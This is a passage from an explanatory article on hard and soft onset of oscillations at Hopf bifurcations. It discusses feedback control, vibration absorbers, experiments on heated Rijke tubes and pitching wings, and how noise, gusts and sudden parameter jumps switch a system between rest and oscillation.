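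All this assumes that the fifth-order term damps the oscillation. If the term is +r⁵ instead, a slightly negative β still gives a soft onset, but the small stable cycle meets a larger unstable one at μ = β²/4 and both disappear. For β = −0.1, the amplitude grows smoothly to 0.22 as μ rises to 0.0025. Above that value of μ, the oscillation grows without limit.

*The Dynamics of Hybrid Metabolic-Genetic Oscillators* (Reznik, Kaper and Segrè, 2013) describes a model gene circuit in which two enzymes convert two substances into each other, and one of the substances regulates the genes for both enzymes. As the inflow of material decreases, the Hopf bifurcation switches from subcritical to supercritical and back again, so the model has two Bautin points. The curve of fold points leaves the Hopf curve at one of them and rejoins it at the other. Where two cycles exist, the smaller is stable and the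 larger is unstable, and a disturbance that pushes the system beyond the larger one eventually eliminates one of the substances.

### Changing the type by feedback

The Hopf point depends only on the linear terms, while β also depends on the quadratic and cubic ones. A designer can therefore change the bifurcation's type without moving the Hopf point. In the worked example with s = −2, a controller that measures x and adds −kx³ to the first equation changes 16β from 2 to 2 − 6k, so the onset is soft for any k above one third. The Hopf point stays at μ = 0 because x³ is negligible compared with x near rest.

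Abed and Fu's *Local Feedback Stabilization and Bifurcation Control, I. Hopf Bifurcation* (1986) turned this idea into a general method. Exactly at the Hopf point, the linear terms neither amplify nor damp small oscillations. The onset is soft if feedback makes the nonlinear terms pull the system back to rest there. Abed and Fu proved that feedback can do this for almost all such systems, and showed how to compute the feedback from a series expansion of the equations. According to Chen and colleagues, systematic work on bifurcation control began with this result.

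Feedback with quadratic rather than cubic terms can also change the type, because both contribute to β. *Local Bifurcation Control in a Rotor-Magnetic Bearing System* (2003) reports that adding certain quadratic terms to the linear control of a rotor held by magnets makes its Hopf bifurcation supercritical. Delayed feedback, which uses an earlier measurement, can also change the type. In *Time-delayed feedback control of unstable periodic orbits near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation* (2010), the type switches when the feedback strength passes a critical value, provided the feedback's phase is suitable.

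The controller needs an accurate value for the equilibrium, because a wrong one would make it push the system away from its natural resting state. Chen and colleagues describe a remedy called a washout filter, which passes changes in a signal and blocks its constant part. The feedback then vanishes at every equilibrium, even if the designer's model is inaccurate.

This method does not work for every system. In *Feedback Stabilization of Steady-State and Hopf Bifurcations*, Wang and Murray (1998) studied cases in which the control has no linear effect on the oscillating motion. They derived conditions under which no sufficiently smooth feedback makes the onset soft while keeping the rest of the system stable. Even if the onset is soft, the system can still jump if the control parameter keeps rising, because of the delay described in the previous section. *Dynamic bifurcations* proposes removing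 this delay with a different controller, which lowers the frequency at the threshold to zero.

### A test in a loop of heated water

In *Rendering a Subcritical Hopf Bifurcation Supercritical*, Yuen and Bau (1996) reported the first experimental test of Abed and Fu's proposal. They bent a glass pipe 3 centimetres wide into an upright ring 76 centimetres across, filled it with water, heated the lower half and cooled the upper half. Warm water rising on one side and cool water sinking on the other drives a circulation, and the equilibrium is steady circulation in one direction.

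Their model measures the heating by the Rayleigh number, the ratio of the buoyancy driving the flow to the effects that resist it. In their scaling, the water starts to circulate when this number reaches 1, and steady circulation loses stability at 16 in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. The model has no large stable limit cycle for the flow to jump to, and beyond 16 the flow is usually chaotic, with irregular swings and occasional reversals of direction.

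The controller measured the temperature difference between the three o'clock and nine o'clock positions and adjusted the heater according to how far that difference deviated from its average. In the model, a correction proportional to the deviation moves the threshold, for example from 16 to about 20.4, but the onset stays hard. A correction proportional to the cube of the deviation leaves the threshold at 16 and, if strong enough, makes the onset soft. In the experiment, the cubic correction changed the heating by 1.2 watts for a deviation of 1 °C and by 150 watts for a deviation of 5 °C.

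Without control, chaotic flow began at about 100 watts. At 330 watts the water reversed direction irregularly and flowed anticlockwise about 63 percent of the time. With the cubic correction on at the same average power, the reversals stopped and the temperature difference oscillated almost regularly, about once every 67 seconds, with fluctuations about 15 percent the size of its average. The correction sometimes required more power than the supply could deliver. When Yuen and Bau based the control on the temperatures at the top and bottom of the ring instead, the signal was less noisy and the heater power varied much less.

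The experiment clearly shows that nonlinear feedback can replace chaos with a nearly regular oscillation. It gives weaker evidence that the onset became soft. In the model, the hysteresis covers only Rayleigh numbers from 15.984 to 16, about 0.1 percent of the threshold. Yuen and Bau could not detect it even without control, so they could not test whether the controller removed it. The model also predicts that the amplitude of the controlled oscillation, relative to the average temperature difference, first grows as the power rises past the threshold. In the experiment, this relative amplitude first shrank and later grew slightly. Yuen and Bau attribute the mismatch to the simplicity of the model, inaccurate estimates of some quantities, and local disturbances where hot water meets the cold section. The measured periods agreed well with the theory.

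### Changing the type with a spring

A designer can also change the type without sensors or a power supply. Engineers often reduce unwanted vibration by attaching a small mass to a structure through a spring and a damper. If the natural frequency of this absorber is close to the structure's, the small mass moves a lot and the damper dissipates the structure's energy. Habib and Kerschen (2016) calculated the effect of an absorber whose spring has a linear part and a cubic part in *Suppression of Limit Cycle Oscillations using the Nonlinear Tuned Vibration Absorber*. Their structure is a standard model of self-oscillation, which can represent a wing in an air stream, and the absorber has 5 percent of the structure's mass.

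The absorber's damper and the linear part of its spring set the threshold at which the structure starts to oscillate. Habib and Kerschen measure the negative damping as a fraction of the damping that would just prevent a displaced structure from oscillating. Without an absorber, the structure starts to oscillate once this fraction exceeds zero. An absorber with the best linear tuning raises the threshold to 0.11.

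When a structure stiffens as it bends and its absorber has a purely linear spring, the type of bifurcation is very sensitive to tuning. The best ratio of the absorber's frequency to the structure's is 0.976. In one set of calculations, onset was hard at a ratio of 0.970 and soft at 0.985. Stiffening may explain this, because it raises the structure's frequency as the amplitude grows and so lowers the effective ratio. An absorber tuned to 0.970 then moves further from its best tuning, so larger oscillations are damped less, while one tuned to 0.985 at first moves closer to it, so they are damped more. A higher ratio would make soft onset more certain, but a ratio of 1 lowers the threshold by about 30 percent.

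The cubic part of the absorber's spring avoids this trade-off because it makes the absorber stiffen along with the structure and stay in tune. With the absorber's cubic coefficient at 0.0136 (in the paper's dimensionless units), the onset was soft at both ratios. The threshold did not change, because the cubic part has no effect on small motions.

A large oscillation could still coexist with rest despite a soft onset, as in the last example of the previous section. With the linear absorber at a ratio of 0.985, the two coexisted over a significant part of the stable range. The first Lyapunov coefficient cannot reveal such an oscillation, so Habib and Kerschen followed the cycles numerically to large amplitude. Raising the absorber's cubic coefficient from 0.0136 to 0.018 removed the dangerous bistable ranges at both tunings and made the remaining oscillations much smaller than with the linear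 absorber. Malher and Kerschen later applied the same kind of absorber to a model airfoil, where it could also delay the onset, prevent a hard onset and reduce the amplitude.

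## Do measured systems behave as the theory says?

Experimenters have measured both types of onset, and the jumps, return paths and bistable ranges broadly match the theory. A heated tube and a wing in a water tunnel each showed both types. The match is hardest to test near the switch between the two types, because the jump and the hysteresis loop are very small there.

### How a hot mesh drives the sound

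The hum in a Rijke tube draws its energy from changes in the heat that the moving air takes from the mesh. A hot wire loses heat faster in a stronger wind, but not in proportion. In the model that Manoj and colleagues describe, the heat grows roughly as the square root of the air speed. If the steady flow past the mesh has speed 1 and the sound adds a speed u, the fluctuation in the heat is proportional to

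√|1/3 + u| − √(1/3).

Here u is the value a short time earlier, because the wire responds with a delay. The 1/3 comes from an empirical formula, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of 1/3 + u matters, not its sign.

Suppose the sound makes the air swing as u = A cos t. Only the part of the heat that varies at the sound's frequency can sustain the sound. The amplitude of this part, divided by A, is 0.87 for a very faint sound, 1.04 at A = 1/3 and 0.25 at A = 1. Relative to its amplitude, a sound with A = 1/3 therefore gets about 20 percent more drive than a very faint one, while a sound with A = 1, which is as strong as the steady flow, gets about 70 percent less. When A = 1, the quantity 1/3 + u is negative for part of each cycle. The modelled heat then rises a second time, so much of its variation is at twice the sound's frequency and does not help sustain the sound.

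A drive that first strengthens and then weakens with amplitude produces hard onset, as the +r³ and −r⁵ terms do in the textbook equation. *Influence of system parameters on the hysteresis characteristics* (Gopalakrishnan and Sujith, 2014) cites an analysis in which Subramanian and colleagues found a subcritical Hopf bifurcation whichever parameter of the tube they varied.

### One tube, two types of onset

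The measurements of soft and hard onset that Manoj and colleagues reproduce come from *Change of criticality in a prototypical thermoacoustic system* (Etikyala and Sujith, 2017). The duct was a metre long and 9.2 centimetres square, with the mesh 25 centimetres from the inlet. Before each run, Etikyala and Sujith played a 157-hertz tone into the cold tube, switched it off and timed its decay. They went ahead only if the decay rate was within 5 percent of 18.5 per second, at which the sound falls to 37 percent of its initial amplitude in eight or nine cycles. This rate measures the real part of the eigenvalues without heating, so the check kept the ordinary damping nearly the same from run to run.

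They then warmed the tube for about 20 minutes and changed the heater power in small steps, waiting two minutes at each step for the temperature to settle. With an air flow of 100 litres per minute, the tube stayed quiet up to 614.3 watts. At that power, the pressure fluctuation jumped by 80 pascals, at least 15 times the average background noise, and the tube hummed at 155 hertz. Raising the power to 630 watts made the hum only slightly louder. When they lowered the power, the hum lasted until 573.1 watts.

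At 60 litres per minute the same tube behaved differently. The hum began at 335.2 watts with a fluctuation of about 7 pascals, only 2 pascals above the average noise, and grew as the square root of the distance past the Hopf point. As the power fell, the hum stopped at 335.8 watts, which agrees with the starting value within the uncertainty of 0.4 watts in each reading.

| Air flow (litres per minute) | Hum begins, power rising | Hum ends, power falling | Bistable range | Size at onset |
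|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 335.2 W | 335.8 W | none found | 2 Pa above the noise |
| 100 | 614.3 W | 573.1 W | 41.2 W (6.7 percent of onset power) | jump of 80 Pa |

The 80-pascal jump also fits the explanation of what limits the hum. A rough estimate from the density of air and the speed of sound is that a tone of this size makes the air velocity at the mesh swing by about 24 centimetres per second. The steady flow is only about 20 centimetres per second, so the hum has reached the amplitudes at which the model's drive is weak.

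Etikyala and Sujith repeated the sweeps at flows from 45 to 105 litres per minute in steps of 5. They found soft onset up to 65 and hard onset from 70, with a bistable range that was very narrow at 70 and widened steadily as the flow increased. This is how a system should behave on either side of a Bautin point.

Their data also allow a closer test. They describe each flow by its Strouhal number, St, which here is the time the air takes to pass a heater wire divided by the time sound takes to travel the length of the tube and back. St is 0.22 at 100 litres per minute and 0.36 at 60. They assume that the cubic coefficient β is proportional to 0.36 − St. Since the width of the bistable range, relative to the onset power, is proportional to β², the range should become about 9 times narrower as the flow falls from 100 to 70 litres per minute. The measured widths are proportional to St^−5.86,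 which gives a factor of about 8, so the two rules nearly agree over these flow rates.

They differ close to the switch, because a power law never reaches zero. The assumed β is still slightly positive at 65 litres per minute, where Etikyala and Sujith report soft onset. Their scaling would make the bistable range there less than 1 watt. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the type of onset changes with the air flow, but gives only a rough value for the flow at which the switch occurs.

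The theory also predicts how much the hum weakens before it stops. In the equation r′ = μr + βr³ − r⁵, the amplitude is √β just after the jump and √(β/2), or 71 percent of that, just before the collapse. *Self-coupling* (2021) reports a Rijke tube with an air flow of 120 litres per minute in which the pressure fluctuation was about 290 pascals at onset and about 200 just before the collapse, a ratio of 69 percent. The close agreement may be partly luck, since both pressures are rounded and the equation is strictly valid only for small oscillations.

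It is less clear why onset is soft at low flow. The square-root law for the heat favours hard onset, and Etikyala and Sujith chose their coefficients to make the equation resemble the measurements, rather than deriving β from the physics of the mesh. The direction of the change also differs between systems. They cite a 2002 study by Lieuwen of a combustor, a chamber with a flame, in which onset was soft at high inlet speed and hard at low speed.

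Moving the mesh can also start and stop the hum. Gopalakrishnan and Sujith held the power at 423 watts and slid the mesh along a similar tube. As it moved inward, the hum began at 19 centimetres from the inlet, was loudest at 33 and stopped abruptly at 36. As the mesh moved back, the hum began at 29 centimetres and lasted until 18. So the tube has a Hopf point with hard onset at each end of the humming region. The bistable range is about 7 centimetres wide at the far end and 1 centimetre wide at the end nearer the inlet.

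### A wing in a water tunnel

A wing on a flexible mount can start to swing in a steady flow, as a bridge deck can twist in the wind. Zhu and Breuer (2023) studied this in *Flow-induced oscillations of pitching swept wings*, using a wing 10 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres long, mounted upright in water flowing at half a metre per second. The wing could only turn about a vertical shaft through its middle, a motion called pitching.

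A motor and a computer took the place of a real spring on the shaft. A sensor measured the twisting force of the water, the computer calculated how the wing would turn if its mount had a chosen stiffness, damping and inertia, and the motor moved the wing accordingly. This loop repeated 4,000 times a second. The experimenters could therefore change the stiffness or inertia without rebuilding anything. Breuer (2022), in *Using Cyber-Physical systems to study the dynamics of unsteady leading edge vortices*, notes that adding simulated inertia also lets a water tunnel reproduce the behaviour of a wing in air, which is much heavier relative to the surrounding fluid than a wing in water.

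The control parameter was the Cauchy number, the strength of the flow relative to the stiffness of the spring. Zhu and Breuer raised it in steps by softening the spring, then lowered it by stiffening the spring again. The wing stayed still when the spring was stiff, but with a softer spring it turned to a small fixed angle, where the force of the water balanced the spring, and trembled slightly. At a critical stiffness the wing began to swing nearly sinusoidally, and the swings grew as the spring softened further. When Zhu and Breuer stiffened the spring again, the large swings continued well past the stiffness at which they had begun, then stopped abruptly. Across the tests, the swings reached between 45 and 120 degrees to each side.

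Zhu and Breuer call this a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, and the sweep has the expected jump and hysteresis loop. But the motion started differently from the textbook account, in which a small oscillation about rest grows because its damping has turned negative. The wing first leaned to one side, and the large swings began when the lean exceeded about 12 degrees, the angle at which the wing stalls. In a stall, the flow separates from the surface and the twisting force suddenly drops. The spring then pushes the wing back the other way, and the swings grow to full size over several cycles.

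This account predicts that the critical stiffness equals the twisting force at the stall angle divided by that angle, both of which can be measured on a wing held still. Zhu and Breuer tested this on five wings, one straight and four swept back by 10 to 25 degrees, and the predicted and measured values agreed closely. Because the calculation involves no oscillation, this agreement suggests that stall determines the onset in this system. The hysteresis loop is good evidence that two states coexist, but weaker evidence that a small unstable limit cycle shrinks onto the equilibrium at the Hopf point.

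The four swept wings all began to swing at about the same Cauchy number, but the point at which the swings stopped depended on the sweep angle. Sweeping the wing back by 10 degrees let the swings continue with a stiffer spring than on the straight wing, while sweeping it back further made them stop sooner.

Zhu, Su and Breuer (2020), in *Nonlinear flow-induced instability of an elastically mounted pitching wing*, found that the onset of oscillation does not depend on the wing's inertia, which makes sense if static stall triggers it. Extinction does depend on inertia, so the bistable range narrows as inertia falls, and at low enough inertia the amplitude changes smoothly with no hysteresis.

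The bistable range widens with inertia because the fold point, where the swings stop, moves to a lower Cauchy number while the onset stays where it is. For heavy wings, the swings stop at a fixed value of the flow speed divided by the product of the swing frequency and the wing width. A heavy wing swings at nearly the natural frequency of its spring and inertia, which is proportional to √(stiffness/inertia). If the inertia doubles, the stiffness must also double to give the same frequency, so the fold point moves to half the Cauchy number. With a lighter wing, the fold point moves up towards the onset and the range closes. This argument applies only while the spring and inertia set the frequency. The lightest wings swing more slowly than their natural frequency because the water's force dominates.

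A second kind of test can locate the unstable limit cycle, which a free wing never settles into. The motor drives the wing through sinusoidal swings of a chosen size and frequency, and the experimenters measure how much energy the water gives the wing in each cycle. A steady free oscillation is possible only where this energy balances the loss to damping. For a heavy wing, this happens at two amplitudes. The larger is that of the stable limit cycle and matches the measured size of the free swings, while the smaller is that of the unstable one. For a light wing, the lower set of balance points corresponds to a stable oscillation, as a soft onset requires.

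Zhu and Breuer (2023), in *A data-driven approach for modeling large-amplitude flow-induced oscillations*, trained a neural network on 475 driven swings and 105 measurements of a wing held still. The network predicted the water's twisting force from the wing's angle, speed and acceleration, and they put this prediction into the equation of motion. Although the training data included no free oscillations, the calculated free swings closely matched the measured ones in size, frequency and growth, for both heavy and light wings. The agreement suggests that the force at each moment depends mainly on the wing's current motion, so the same equation of motion can account for both types of onset.

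### Two wells of light

A slow response can produce a loop just as two coexisting stable states can, and an optical experiment shows how to tell these causes apart. Peters, Schnorrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Limit Cycles in a Photonic Dimer with Tuneable Non-Hermitian Interactions*, trapped light between two mirrors about 1.4 micrometres apart. Two shallow dents in one mirror formed wells, and light could leak from one to the other. A dye between the mirrors absorbed and re-emitted the light, and a laser supplied energy mainly to the dye in one well. The gain and loss of light in each well depended on how much light was already there, which made the system nonlinear.

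Light detectors recorded the brightness of each well. As the dye warmed, the two wells drifted into tune with each other and out again. Their brightness was steady at first, oscillated about 280 million times a second while they were nearly in tune, and then became steady again. When plotted against each other, the two brightnesses formed a cluster of points in the steady state and a ring during the oscillation. Peters and colleagues then varied the laser power and the longest wavelength the cavity would hold, and found oscillations in one connected region of these settings, roughly where their equations predicted.

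They simulated the hysteresis instead of measuring it, because oscillations in the relevant range should run at 1.5 to 5 billion cycles a second, too fast for the detectors to follow. The simulations used the equations they had tested at lower frequencies. At a wavelength of 586 nanometres, the simulated upward and downward sweeps followed slightly different paths, forming a small loop. But at any fixed laser power inside the loop, the plot showed either a cluster or a ring, never both. The loop came from the dye's delayed response, and the onset was soft.

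At 588 nanometres the loop was clear, and a single laser power produced both a cluster and a ring. Random fluctuations switched the system back and forth between them, which shows that the two states coexist. The test works for any system that an experimenter can hold at one setting for long enough, but the hysteresis of this system is still a prediction.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowds. In later tests, its engineers, Arup, sent growing numbers of people across one span. The sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking, then rose abruptly when a few more joined. Arup also found that a walker's average sideways push was proportional to the deck's speed and acted in the direction the deck was moving. Each walker therefore cancels a certain amount of damping, and the sway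 grows once the crowd has cancelled all of it.

This explains the threshold but not the type of bifurcation, because a force proportional to speed belongs to the linear part of the equations. Published models disagree about the role of walking in step. In *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (2005), Strogatz and colleagues model walkers who fall into step as the deck begins to move. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021), Belykh and colleagues argue that walkers who are out of step already supply the negative damping, and that any falling into step comes later. The onset could be hard if walkers push harder relative to the motion as the sway increases, and should be soft if they push less because they stop or change their gait. An abrupt rise in sway as people join fits either a hard onset or a steep soft one. Whether the onset is hard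 or soft therefore remains open without a test for hysteresis, such as removing walkers a few at a time from a swaying span.

### Step size, heating rate and noise

The type of bifurcation reported for a Rijke tube can depend on the size of the steps in heater power. At the lowest of eight air flows, Gopalakrishnan and Sujith first changed the power by 2 watts at a time. The upward and downward curves seemed to coincide, although the pressure still jumped at onset. With steps of 0.5 watts, they found a narrow hysteresis loop. They found loops at three other low flows in the same way and concluded that onset was hard at every flow they tested. They warned against calling a bifurcation supercritical before checking with fine enough steps.

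The earlier experiment found hard onset even at its lowest flow, 1.25 grams of air per second. This is about 60 litres per minute, where Etikyala and Sujith later reported soft onset. The two results need not conflict, because the tubes differed. In the earlier experiment, a blower sucked air through the tube, and the hum began at 337 watts with a flow of roughly 115 litres per minute. In the later one, a compressor pushed the air in, and the hum needed 614 watts at 100 litres per minute. The switch between hard and soft onset may lie at a lower flow in the earlier tube. But the earlier tube still had hard onset at Strouhal numbers above 0.4, while the later one had soft onset at 0.36. Etikyala and Sujith suggest that the Strouhal number determines the type of onset in their tube, but these results show that it cannot do so alone across different tubes.

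Changing the power too fast can shift the apparent onset in either direction. Manoj and colleagues show three recordings in which the heater voltage rose steadily at different rates. The faster it rose, the further past the Hopf point the hum appeared. In a tube with hard onset, a sudden large step can instead set off the hum below the Hopf point. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* studies this effect. The two-minute waits in the sweeps guard against both errors, but they make the experiments long, and the temperature of the tube has to stay under control throughout.

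In *Effect of external noise on the hysteresis characteristics of a thermoacoustic system* (Gopalakrishnan and Sujith, 2015), the bistable range of a Rijke tube narrowed as the added noise grew stronger. Above a certain noise level, the jump disappeared and a hard onset looked continuous. Noise can push the silent tube into the hum before the Hopf point and push the humming tube back into silence before the fold point, so the two transitions occur at closer parameter values.

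Gopalakrishnan, Tony and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic bifurcations in a prototypical thermoacoustic system*, plotted how often each amplitude occurred rather than a single value. With the tube quiet and background noise at 2 percent of the hum's amplitude at the Hopf point, the distribution had one peak below the fold point, two in the bistable range and one above the Hopf point. When a loudspeaker raised the noise to 50 percent, the hysteresis loop vanished and the distribution had one peak at every heater power.

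Two peaks are thus good evidence of two stable states, but their relative heights in this experiment mean little. The quiet tube did not switch between silence and sound by itself, so the experimenters started the hum with a ten-second loudspeaker burst halfway through the recording. The time the tube spent in each state, and therefore the height of each peak, depended on when they applied the burst.

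Noise also makes it less certain that the onset at 60 litres per minute is soft. The average noise in that experiment was about 5 pascals and the hum began at about 7, so a hard onset with a jump of only a few pascals could have looked the same. The square-root growth favours a soft onset, but the two types are almost identical near a Bautin point. The onset at 100 litres per minute is clearly hard, because the bistable range is about 100 times the uncertainty in the heater power.

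## Where rest and oscillation are both stable, what starts or stops the oscillation?

In the bistable range, whether a system rests or oscillates depends on which basin of attraction it is in. At a fixed parameter value, the oscillation starts or stops only when something, such as a single kick or random noise, pushes the system across the boundary between the two basins. A sudden change in the parameter can also cause a crossing. Crossing is often much harder in one direction than the other, so an oscillation that starts easily may be difficult to stop.

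### The boundary between the basins

Manoj and colleagues compare the resting system to a ball in a hollow. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a large push sends it over the rim into another hollow. In a system that can oscillate, the unstable limit cycle acts as the rim. When two variables, such as position and velocity, describe the state, this cycle is a closed loop around the resting state. Without a disturbance, the system cannot cross this loop, because the state at the crossing point would have two different futures.

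With three or more variables, a loop cannot separate one region from another, just as a hoop cannot divide a room in two. The boundary is instead a surface that contains the unstable cycle. A system that starts exactly on this surface approaches the unstable cycle, but the slightest disturbance sends it to one side or the other.

A system can have such a boundary without having a Hopf point. In 1944 the Soviet mathematician Mstislav Keldysh studied a damper for suppressing flutter, an oscillation in which part of an aircraft draws energy from the air flowing past it. The damper opposes the motion with a constant friction force Φ plus a force of κ times the square of the velocity. Leonov and Kuznetsov (2018), in *On the Keldysh Problem of Flutter Suppression*, re-examined the model with modern methods. Suppose the mass and stiffness are 1, the net negative damping is n and the peak speed of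 the swing is v. The energy gained and lost over a cycle then balance when

πnv² = 4Φv + (8/3)κv³.

With Φ = 0.2 and κ = 1, this has no solution until n reaches 0.93, the fold point. At n = 1.3 there is an unstable cycle at v = 0.23 and a stable one at v = 1.30. In swings slower than the unstable cycle, friction removes more energy than the air supplies. This remains true of small enough motions however large n becomes, so rest stays stable and only a large enough disturbance can start flutter.

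The balance equation assumes that the swing is sinusoidal, which is a poor approximation when friction is strong. In one of Leonov and Kuznetsov's simulations, with Φ = 3, both cycles had vanished at a value of n where the approximation still predicts them.

Leonov and Kuznetsov call the outer cycle a hidden attractor, meaning a stable state whose basin of attraction contains no points very close to any equilibrium. Someone who starts every test close to rest will never find it. The large oscillation in an ordinary bistable range is hidden in the same way.

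### Kicks and gusts

Rocket engineers call it "triggering" when a disturbance sets off a pressure oscillation in an engine that would otherwise run steadily. In laboratory studies of triggering, the disturbance usually comes from a loudspeaker.

The size of a kick is not a reliable guide to its effect, because some small disturbances grow for a while before they decay. Consider the equations

x′ = −x + 10y

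y′ = −2y.

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so every disturbance eventually dies out. A kick that sets x to 1 starts to fade at once, but a kick that sets y to 1 first drives x up to 2.5. If nonlinear terms put the basin boundary near x = 2, the kick to y could start a lasting oscillation while an equally large kick to x could not. According to Manoj and colleagues, this temporary growth, together with nonlinear effects, helps small disturbances set off the hum in heated tubes.

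In *Aeroelastic response of an airfoil to gusts*, Menon and Mittal (2020) simulated how a gust can affect a wing below its flutter speed, the speed at which small oscillations begin to grow. The wing could pivot against a spring about a point one third of the way back from its front edge. They first calculated how much energy the wing gains from the flow or loses to it during swings of different sizes and frequencies. At a flow speed roughly 15 percent below the flutter speed, the wing lost energy in swings of less than about 3 degrees and gained energy in swings between about 3 and 7 degrees.

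They then sent an upward gust past the wing. It turned the wing by about 3 degrees, just enough to start an oscillation, which slowly grew to 7 degrees and stayed there after the gust had gone. A stronger gust pushed the wing beyond 7 degrees, and the oscillation shrank back to 7. The gust therefore determined whether the oscillation started but not its final size.

When Menon and Mittal moved the pivot to the middle of the wing, swings of every size lost energy at this speed. The stronger gust then left a motion of only about half a degree. This change removed the large oscillation, so the designer no longer had to keep every disturbance below a limit.

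Above the flutter speed, the original wing had two stable oscillations. One gust initially deflected the wing by 4.98 degrees, and the oscillation settled at about 3 degrees. A gust nearly twice as strong initially deflected it by 5.85 degrees, and the oscillation grew to about 37 degrees. The two initial deflections differed by less than one degree but lay on opposite sides of the basin boundary.

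These results show that a gust can trigger flutter, but not how often this happens to aircraft. In the case below the flutter speed, the weaker gust's upward speed peaked at about 1.2 times the speed of the oncoming flow. The spring had no damping, and the simulated flow was more like the flow around a large insect than around an aircraft wing.

### A jump in heater voltage

*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* describes the first experimental demonstration, in March 2026, that a sudden change in the control parameter can start an oscillation below the Hopf point. "Tipping" here means a switch from one state to another, and the "shock" is a jump in heater voltage.

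The experimenters used a horizontal Rijke tube with an air flow of 100 litres per minute, a flow rate at which onset is hard. They first changed the voltage in small steps and waited four minutes at each. From ten sets of sweeps, they located the Hopf point at 2.26 ± 0.04 volts and the fold point at 2.08 ± 0.04 volts.

They then brought the tube to 2.16 volts, inside the bistable range, in two ways. In ten trials, they raised the voltage steadily by 3 millivolts a second, which took 12 minutes, and the tube stayed quiet every time. In ten others, they raised it slowly to 0.50 volts, then jumped to 2.16 volts in 0.3 milliseconds. The tube began to hum every time, and the pressure fluctuations grew from 4 to 300 pascals.

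Crossing the Hopf point cannot explain the difference, because the final voltage was the same. Ordinary noise is also unlikely to explain it, because noise did not start the hum in any of the slow runs. Varying the rate of the slow rise that preceded the jump, up to 5 millivolts a second, made no difference either.

According to the experimenters, the jump in heater power moves the system across the basin boundary by quickly raising the temperature of the heated mesh. Heater power is a parameter, but mesh temperature is part of the system's state. In their mathematical model, the hum started whenever the mesh temperature exceeded 1.29 times the air temperature, with both measured from absolute zero. A fairly small jump could start the hum if it ended close to the Hopf point, but a jump that ended farther below that point had to be larger.

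The experiment is strong evidence that the route to 2.16 volts matters, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The mesh temperature comes only from the model, because the available sensors respond too slowly to follow it. The simulation also tests an easier case than the experiment. In dimensionless units of power, the model's fold point is at 1.45 and its Hopf point is at 2.05. The main simulated jump ends at 2.04, which is 98 percent of the way across the bistable range, whereas the real jump ended less than halfway across.

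A threshold temperature also does not explain the slow runs. If the tube stays quiet, a fixed voltage should eventually bring the mesh to the same temperature whether the voltage jumped or crept up. The speed of heating must therefore matter in some other way. For example, after a jump the mesh may be hot while the tube walls are still cool, which could temporarily lower the Hopf point. In the model, the sharp rise in temperature coincides with the start of the hum, so the hum may be causing part of the rise. Faster temperature measurements could help distinguish these possibilities.

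Manoj and colleagues cite an earlier Rijke tube experiment in which Tony and colleagues found that the rate of change needed to start the hum also depended on the initial condition. If the tube already contains some sound, its state is closer to the basin boundary, so a slower change can be enough.

### How long noise takes

Noise acts as a long series of small kicks, and the system crosses the boundary when enough of them push it outward before it recovers. If crossing takes ten outward kicks in a row, and each kick has a one-half chance of being outward, the chance that any given run of ten succeeds is 1 in 1,024. If the boundary is twice as far away and crossing takes twenty outward kicks in a row, the chance is about 1 in a million. Doubling the distance therefore makes the wait about a thousand times longer.

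The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out a more exact version of this argument in 1940. When the noise is weak, the average waiting time is roughly proportional to

e^(B/D),

where D measures the strength of the noise and B is a barrier. To find B for the textbook equation r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵, we add up the inward pull at every amplitude between rest and the unstable cycle. Near the Hopf point B is about μ²/4. The waiting time grows so steeply because B appears in an exponent.

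At μ = −0.1, where the unstable cycle has a radius of 0.34, noise with D = 0.0002 makes the resting system jitter by about 0.045 in each direction and takes about 1.8 million time units on average to start the oscillation. At μ = −0.05, the radius is 0.23, and the same noise takes only a few hundred time units. A system can therefore stay at rest for years in one part of its bistable range, then start to oscillate almost at once after a modest change in the parameter.

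Noise must also cross a barrier to stop the oscillation. At μ = −0.1, this barrier is about 14 times higher than the barrier for starting it, so noise that eventually starts the oscillation will practically never stop it. The two barriers are equal at μ = −0.1875, three quarters of the way from the Hopf point to the fold point. Closer to the fold point, noise stops the oscillation more easily than it starts it. Waiting for noise to end the oscillation is therefore realistic only if the system is near the fold point or the noise is strong.

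The frequency content of the noise matters as well as its strength. Manoj and colleagues report that low-frequency noise starts the hum in heated tubes more effectively than high-frequency noise. Pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies, works better than white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. In a tube with a flame, Jegadeesan and Sujith found that noise could start the oscillation at a much lower strength than a steady tone needed.

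Tanweer and Khasawneh (2025), in *P-Bifurcations in Stochastic Flutter Model Under Turbulence*, simulated a wing in different types of gust. When the air speed varied as in standard models of turbulence, bursts of oscillation appeared at a mean speed of 4.5, whereas a nearly regular variation at the same mean speed produced only decaying motion. But bursts can also occur when rest is the only stable state, because noise keeps disturbing a weakly damped system. The simulations did not test whether rest and flutter could both be stable without turbulence, so they do not show that noise carried the wing across a basin boundary.

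### Stopping a nerve with one pulse

A kick can also stop an oscillation if it has the right size and timing. In the textbook equation at μ = −0.1, the full oscillation has an amplitude of 0.94. Suppose the kick shifts the position instantly and leaves the velocity unchanged. When the swing is at its far right, a shift to the left of between 0.61 and 1.28 puts the system inside the unstable cycle, and the oscillation dies out. After a smaller or larger shift, the system is still outside the unstable cycle, and the oscillation recovers. Even a shift of 0.94 works during only about 11 percent of each cycle.

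At μ = −0.01, the unstable cycle is smaller, so the best shift works during only about 3 percent of each oscillation. As the system approaches the Hopf point, it therefore becomes easier to start the oscillation with a kick and harder to stop it with one.

The best-known test of this idea used the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to insert wires into. A steady electric current can make the axon fire repeatedly, which is a limit cycle in the fibre's voltage. In the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the axon at 6.3 °C, rest and repetitive firing are both stable at currents between about 6.3 and 9.8 microamperes per square centimetre. At the upper end of this range, rest loses stability in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation.

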